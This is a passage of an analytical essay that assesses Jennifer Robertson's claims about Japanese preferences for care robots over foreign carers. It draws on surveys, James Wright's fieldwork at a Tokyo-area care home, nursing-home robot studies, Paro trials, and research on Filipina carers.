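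The survey question's wording could greatly affect the answers. If respondents could not choose a Japanese professional carer, the question left out the person most likely to look after them. "Robot" might have meant a humanoid that lifts people out of bed or a bathtub that washes them. A preference for a robot over a foreigner might also reflect worry about being misunderstood in an emergency rather than attachment to a homogeneous nation.

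The survey's timing is also a problem. If the finding comes from the Economist article, people answered by 2005, about three years before Japan began to accept foreign carers. Few of them could have had a foreign carer, and practically none a robot one, so most were comparing two things they had only imagined. Tens of thousands of foreigners have since gone into nursing care, so the survey is a poor guide to what elderly people think now.

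Robertson's later statements are broader. In the abstract of her 2014 article, she refers to "nationwide surveys" and describes Japanese citizens in general as more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers. McCoy's report of the 2016 talk again attributes the preference to the elderly, and adds that more than 80% of them would like their own robot caregiver. That figure shows only that they like the idea of a robot, since someone who wants one might be equally happy with a Filipino nurse. The figure also needs checking against its source, because McCoy's report gives the budget of Innovation 25 as $24 million, while Robertson's essay gives it as $26 billion.

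Robertson warns that officials can use such surveys to manipulate opinion. Her warning applies to this example, because the ministry whose data she cites was also promoting the robot industry. Reporting that old people preferred robots would strengthen the case for funding robots.

Other research gives little reason to think that Japan is exceptional. Wright notes that some surveys find Japanese enthusiasm for robots comparable to that in other developed countries, and studies have found anxiety about robots as well as approval. *Robots Instead of Immigrants*, a 2019 article on Japanese migration policy, reports that public opinion throughout the developed world leans toward rejecting foreigners and that Japan is not the worst case. Neither finding rules out a preference for robots over foreign carers in Japan. But if Japanese views of robots and of foreigners are both fairly ordinary, people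 in Germany or Italy might well answer the same question similarly, and there would then be less about Japan for the ideology of homogeneity to explain.

Newer evidence has not settled whether people in Japan prefer robots to foreign carers. Nishio and colleagues gave out questionnaires at lectures and seminars to measure how many people had heard of Paro, not whether anyone would choose it over a foreign carer. Wright questions the common assumption that elderly Japanese are xenophobic and refuse foreign carers, and cites the anthropologist Beata Świtek, who found Japanese media portraying migrant carers as kind and filial.

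Wright also found that many roboticists believed foreign workers would be hard to integrate into Japanese care, a belief far less common among the carers and residents he met. Some of the people Robertson talked to were roboticists, who could have been wrong about the people they were designing for. That would remove some of the support for her claim about the elderly, but it wouldn't affect her claim about the promoters of robots.

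### The stereotype of a robot-loving Japan

Robertson's 2010 essay comes closest to the stereotype she later warned against in its account of Shinto. She writes that vital forces called *kami* are present in trees and rocks, and also in dolls, cars and robots. The word for life, *inochi*, can mean a power that passes between generations, the time between birth and death, or the essential quality of a thing, including a manufactured one. From this she concludes that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe". She contrasts this way of thinking with that of Europe and America, where people distinguish sharply between the living and the nonliving.

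Explanations of this kind predate household robots. *The Meaning of Robots* (2014), from MIGA, an institute at Meiji University, describes how commentators in Japan offered them when Japanese manufacturers were filling their factories with machines. The commentators said that Westerners put humankind above the rest of creation and so could not accept robots as equals at work, while the Japanese shared the world with the non-human. They pointed to workers who named their robots after pop singers. This explanation flatters the people who offer it, and if it fits welding arms and robot seals equally well, it may be too flexible to trust.

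Reviewers have noticed the problem in Robertson's book as well. Felix Borthwick, in a 2020 review, objects that the book's discussion of religion rests on generalizations about Buddhism and Shinto. Shibe and Tebble say that Robertson, who strongly opposes essentialism about identity, sometimes writes about "the Japanese" and how "they" see the world. The criticism matters more for her than for most writers on robots. If homogeneity is a myth, explaining Japanese behavior by a single Japanese way of thinking partly repeats that myth.

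Robertson's case does not depend on Shinto, because her 2010 essay gives more ordinary explanations for Japanese attitudes to robots. Japanese comics and cartoons are full of friendly robots such as Astro Boy, while American films have favored murderous ones. Japanese companies tried out their robots on visitors to expositions, whereas in the United States the military was the main investor in robots. Journalists often give the first explanation. A 2018 Taipei Times report on a Tokyo nursing home with 20 models of robot, for example, attributed positive attitudes largely to popular media.

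Explanations based on media and marketing also allow for attitudes to change, as they seem to do. In 2003 Honda advertised its humanoid robot Asimo in an American magazine as part of an American family, then withdrew the picture after a backlash. By 2014 a team in the United States was presenting Jibo, a small talking device, as "the first family robot". A difference rooted in religion would be unlikely to narrow in only eleven years.

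Paro's uptake in Japan is not clear evidence of a national passion for robots. Nishio and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it had not spread as far in Japan as in other countries. Yet about 3,000 of the 5,000 Paros in use were in Japan, according to The Independent's *How robots could help care for Japan's ageing population*. Nishio and colleagues may have been judging its spread by something other than numbers, such as its acceptance in medical care. Even for a device that costs ¥400,000, 3,000 is a small number in a country of more than 120 million people.

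Some Japanese people are still very attached to their robots. Gray (2026), in a thesis based on fieldwork in Japan, describes a grassroots initiative called Robot Friendly, which helps owners take their robots out in public as members of the family. These families resemble the household Robertson describes, but enthusiasts started the initiative, not the state. The enthusiasts also chose to live with a robot, while a nursing home resident may never have chosen to.

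## What robots mean for the people receiving care

Robertson has written far more about the people who design and promote care robots than about the people who receive care. In her interviews about *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, she judges the machines but does not describe any nursing home resident's experience of one. According to Wenger, the book's chapter on disability explains why disabled people's experience and expertise matter in robotics research, but it is harder to learn from Robertson's work what frail older people think of lifting robots.

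### Robertson's view of the machines

Robertson's doubts about unfinished robots and flattering videos apply to almost the whole civilian market. She gave White only two possible exceptions, factory robots and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. She told Huang that Pepper, a talking humanoid that SoftBank brought to market, "tends to malfunction a lot". She thinks humanoids have been useful mainly for their spin-offs. For example, work on Honda's Asimo led to lumbar supports for nurses who lift patients. Apart from Paro, the eldercare machines she praises are similarly plain. Her book ends with a chapter called "Robot Reality Check", and Wenger finds the conclusion hopeful but free of "whimsical robot dreams".

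Robertson also told White that technology can bring certain freedoms but "can also be experienced as repressive and even alarming". She was explaining how robots carry the values of the state and the companies that fund them. She did not say who experiences technology this way or relate the remark to nursing homes, though it could apply to them.

Other writers make stronger objections. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robot companions comfort old people largely by deceiving them. In 2012, Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed the loss of human contact among the risks. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, recalls Sherry Turkle's view that robots may one day care for us but will never care about us. Robertson raised none of these objections when she praised Paro to Huang for remembering people's names and reacting when they pet it.

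### Three robots at Sakura

James Wright's fieldwork is the best check on her judgments. He spent three months with engineers at the national institute that ran the government's main care robot project, then seven months at a public care home near Tokyo that he calls Sakura. Wright counted 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose mean age was 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability. The home tried three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro; and Pepper, which led recreation. Each trial lasted six weeks, according to Allison's review of Wright's 2023 book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*.

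The carers rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, although it should have been the easiest to accept. Wright told Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that more than 80% of the carers reported back pain. Allison mentions 400 lifts a day, presumably for the whole home, since Marshall says staff lifted each resident who needed it eight times a day. But the carers wanted to care with their own hands, and one said the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

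The robots also created work for staff. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, recounts that carers had to move Hug into place before using it to move a resident, and that it was too large for some rooms and corridors and held up everyone else. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes an account of the research in which staff also had to boot the robots up, clean them, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them in use and put them away afterwards.

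These chores left carers at Sakura doing more manual work for the robots and less of the communication that required skill, which is what Wright means by deskilling. During a transfer, a carer normally talks and jokes with the resident, and may notice an early sign of illness. Wright told Danely that engineers tended to see care as a series of separate physical and verbal steps, a view he calls "algorithmic care". Someone who thinks of a transfer as moving a body from bed to chair will not count the conversation as part of it.

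The carers also felt further from the residents. They described good care with the word *yorisou*, which Danely translates as "snuggling up", and a machine that did the lifting or led the singing came between them and the resident. The home could not recover the cost of the robots by employing fewer people, because residents got little from the machines unless staff took part. The manager decided that none of the three robots had saved enough labor, and the home did not keep them. According to Marshall, the national government had spent more than $300 million on care robots by 2018, when the world market for them was worth $48 million.

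Wright concludes that the robots "displaced rather than replaced human labor". Six-week trials at one home are a narrow basis for that conclusion, especially since any new machine takes the most work at the start. But he also interviewed staff at several homes that had bought robots, and found that people had largely stopped using them within a few months. Sakura's staff were not hostile to technology. They kept records on iPads and later adopted robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors.

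Wright's evidence strongly supports Robertson's preference for dull machines over humanoids, but gives less support to her reliance on roboticists. The publicly funded engineers he met did not necessarily share the government's grand visions and mostly wanted to get on with their own projects. One told him that he did not know whether robots were a practical solution.

### What residents and their families thought

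The staff at Sakura objected to the robots more than the residents did. Allison reports that some residents welcomed the robots, particularly Paro, or did not mind them. One resident, whom Wright calls Ito, had dementia and was fond of animals. She wanted to eat with Paro and take it to her room, and she began to speak to people less. Some carers thought the robot was good for her, but others feared it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw.

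Hundt, a robotics researcher, thinks Wright's book pays too little attention to how residents like Ito saw things. Paro may have comforted her, or given her an excuse to leave a noisy room. Hundt also suggests that some residents who become intensely attached to Paro may have undiagnosed autism, though nothing in the account of Ito indicates this. The criticism about residents' perspectives is fair, and it applies even more to Robertson than to Wright. Ito's attachment could have been a symptom or a preference. It is hard to tell without her own account, though that may have been difficult to get.

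Relatives can report some of what residents feel. For *Professional Women and Elder Care in Contemporary Japan*, Aronsson (2022) interviewed 12 career women in Tokyo with aging parents or in-laws. Yoshie, a civil servant, said her 76-year-old father felt less pain under his arms when Hug lifted him than when a person did. He also seemed to enjoy a half-hour exercise session with Pepper. Mayumi, an investment banker, felt guilty and lonely when she saw a machine lift her mother-in-law in and out of the bath, though her mother-in-law did not complain. Another interviewee called her mother a "guinea pig".

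Several of the daughters found lifting devices colder than humanoids, which at least seemed friendly. Robertson ranks the lifting devices higher, but she is judging whether the machines work rather than how it felt to watch them.

Yoshie also said she would rather her father spent time with a robot than with "someone who does not speak the language properly". This is close to the preference Robertson attributes to elderly Japanese, although it comes from a daughter and her complaint is about language. She said she would also prefer a robot to an emotionally distant carer of any nationality.

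### Robots that make it easier to hire migrants

Robertson usually presents robots and migrants as alternatives, but Wright argues that a care home could use robots to make migrants easier to employ. Japanese carers told him that foreigners could not be properly accepted in the job partly because they did not know traditional Japanese songs. Singing mattered at Sakura, which had frequent karaoke, weekly music therapy and visits from a volunteer chorus. If a robot could lead the songs and speak to residents in Japanese, a foreign carer could do the physical work and look after the robot. Wright calls such care "culturally odorless", meaning that it no longer depends on the carer's culture. The job would then be easier for a newcomer to fill, but also easier to treat as unskilled, with worse pay and less security.

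This was a prediction, and Pepper could not yet fulfil it. The manager wanted it to sing local songs, but the trial model did not let him choose songs. Ordinary software may do more to bring in migrants. Ikeuchi (2023), in *How Japan Grapples with Care Shortage amid Population Aging*, describes a record-keeping system with icons and voice entry, designed partly for aging Japanese staff. Such features also help foreign carers who speak Japanese but struggle to write it.

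The complaint about songs also suggests that carers had doubts about foreign colleagues, even if fewer than the roboticists did. Wright makes that comparison only in a note, and says he had no space to discuss the views of carers and residents in detail.

### Bed sensors and the quality of care

The more favorable evidence comes largely from homes that use bed monitors, the most common type of robot in Japanese nursing homes. Sakura's three robots did not include one. For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, and 265 answered both times, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*. Homes that adopted robots reported less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, which bedridden people develop from lying too long in one position.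 Their carers also shifted effort toward tasks that need a "human touch", the opposite of what happened at Sakura.

ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports a 26% fall in pressure ulcers and a 7% fall in night-time accidents. ITIF, an American technology think tank, attributes these falls to the robots, but the economists write only that robots are "associated with" better care. Surveying the same homes twice helps rule out lasting differences between them, such as size, as the cause, but a new manager might have bought robots and improved the nursing in the same year.

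Extra staff may also explain some of the fall in ulcers. Homes that adopted robots gained staff too, and *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, based on surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes between 2020 and 2024, found fewer ulcers where there were more staff per resident. The same study found no link between staffing and restraints, so extra staff are less likely to explain why the use of restraints fell. Bed sensors are a plausible reason, because a home that ties residents down to stop them falling out of bed at night has less need to do so if an alarm sounds when someone gets up.

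Care homes have to be selective about robots. Ikeuchi describes how Zenkoukai, a care operator in Tokyo, tried more than 130 kinds of robots and other devices in three years and kept 20. The 20 included a lifting robot of the kind Sakura rejected and a humanoid for recreation, but the greatest gains in productivity came from monitors and record-keeping software. The number of residents per carer at Zenkoukai rose from 1.86 in 2015 to 2.82 in 2021, compared with a national average of 2 and a legal limit of 3.

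By these figures, Zenkoukai needed about a third fewer carers for the same number of residents. This is evidence against any general claim that robots cannot replace labor in care homes, though the figures come from an operator that developed some of the software. They also don't measure whether residents were happy to share a carer with more people.

Robertson's word "repressive" seems to fit monitors best. One of Zenkoukai's devices is a ceiling camera almost directly above the bed. It sends pictures to staff only when it detects something unusual, and a carer can then speak to the resident through it. At a robot fair in Osaka, Ikeuchi heard a leading roboticist tell the audience that "monitoring" was a polite word for surveillance. A resident might still prefer a camera to a restraint, and for that person the device would bring both things Robertson mentions, a certain freedom and a loss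 of it.

### Trials of Paro

Researchers have run more controlled trials of Paro than of most other care robots. They often report results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

*g* = *J* × (mean of robot group − mean of comparison group) / pooled standard deviation

*J* = 1 − 3 / (4(*N* − 2) − 1), where *N* is the total number of participants

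In *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia*, Nam and Park (2024) combined 20 randomized trials, 16 of which tested Paro, and found a small overall benefit. The effect size was 0.286, and values between 0.2 and 0.5 are conventionally considered small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the robot group would do better than about 61% of the comparison group.

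The 20 trials also provide less evidence than 20 separate studies would. Two of the studies list the same 103 residents in Hong Kong, with the same average age and test scores, and some of the Paro studies also appear to overlap.

Nam and Park say that their results highlight the effectiveness of "humanoid-type robots", which bears on Robertson's doubts about humanoids. Two of their three humanoid studies, both from Hong Kong, tested Kabochan, a talking soft toy in the shape of a small boy, which Sakura's manager dismissed as "not a real robot". Kabochan may well be a good companion, but it is very different from the housekeeping humanoids of Innovation 25. The third study tested a robot called Sil-Bot at a dementia center in South Korea.

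Results for particular symptoms are mixed. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a 2019 review, pooled two trials and found that Paro reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.61). It found no effect on depression. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a 2026 review, had four trials with 484 people. It also estimated a reduction in agitation of 0.32, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.71, so there may have been no benefit. The largest of the four trials found no significant difference between Paro and usual care.

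A Japanese trial of the robot Paro suggests that carers may benefit more clearly than residents. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned six group homes for people with dementia to have Paro for an hour either once or three times a week. Staff put the robot on a table in the common room and otherwise left residents to interact with it on their own. The trial lasted a month in each home, and the analysis included 85 residents.

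Carers then rated the severity of the residents' symptoms and their own distress at them. Carers' distress fell by 3.29 points more in the three-times-a-week group than in the once-a-week group, on a scale of 0 to 60 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Symptom severity fell by 1.98 points more, on a scale of 0 to 36, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The trial has several weaknesses. It had no group without Paro, so it can show only whether more Paro is better than less. The pandemic ended it early, with far fewer people than planned, and the two groups differed considerably at the start. The carers who gave the ratings would have known how often the robot came. The researchers left out anyone who disliked Paro. Shibata, who invented Paro and is technical director of a robot company, is a co-author, although he did not collect or analyze the data.

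Robertson is right that Paro can work as therapy, though the average effect is small and some residents will not feel it at all. The Japanese trial also weakens one of Wright's objections, because carers did little beyond fetching the robot, putting it away and making sure nobody monopolized it, and still reported less strain.

### Who is willing to use a robot at home

Robertson's early essays are about robots in the family home, where there is less evidence that people use them. In a survey published in January 2026, Chiba University researchers asked people whether they would want a home-care robot for themselves or a relative. The university describes 4,890 participants but reports results from 1,122 potential users and 83 developers, so perhaps only a quarter of those approached gave usable answers. People who agree to answer a questionnaire about robots may also like robots more than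 most people do.

The university reports that respondents were broadly open to care robots, with conditions. About 80% of users would share data such as their vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share them with robotics companies. People under 65 were the most willing to use a robot but are the least likely to need one soon, so the survey is better evidence of future demand, and of the wishes of people with aging parents, than of what the very old want. It also does not show whether people would choose a robot over a foreign carer.

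### Filipina carers, robots and care as a resource

Ikeuchi compares robots with Filipina carers and finds that Japanese policy treats both as a quantity of labor. She draws on the anthropologist Elana Buch, who describes care as both a practice between people and a resource that can run short. In 2022 Ikeuchi interviewed 25 Filipino migrants, 20 of whom had worked in care. Many were women who had come to Japan decades earlier to work in bars, married Japanese men and started care work in middle age.

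These care workers were often very good at dealing with residents, the part of the job that is hardest to teach. A 61-year-old woman told Ikeuchi that when she helps old men use the toilet, she suggests they go on a honeymoon, and everyone laughs. She had learned her Japanese from customers and family life. Women like her tend to do badly in written exams, so their skill with residents rarely earns them promotion.

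The newer visas favor what an examination can measure. Most carers who come on them stay for only a few years, which may be too short to learn to joke with a frightened man in Japanese. Robot policy is similarly biased toward what can be measured, because officials judge its success by the number of residents each carer can cover, sometimes calculated to a decimal place. The cabinet's 2026 calculation, which counts technology and foreign carers together, is a literal example of what Ikeuchi describes.

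Ikeuchi accepts that technology could improve care as a practice if carers used the time it saved to be with residents. But when the article appeared in 2023, there was already pressure to let homes with robots have four residents per carer instead of three. Under such a rule, a home could use the saved time to look after more people, and each resident might get no more attention than before.
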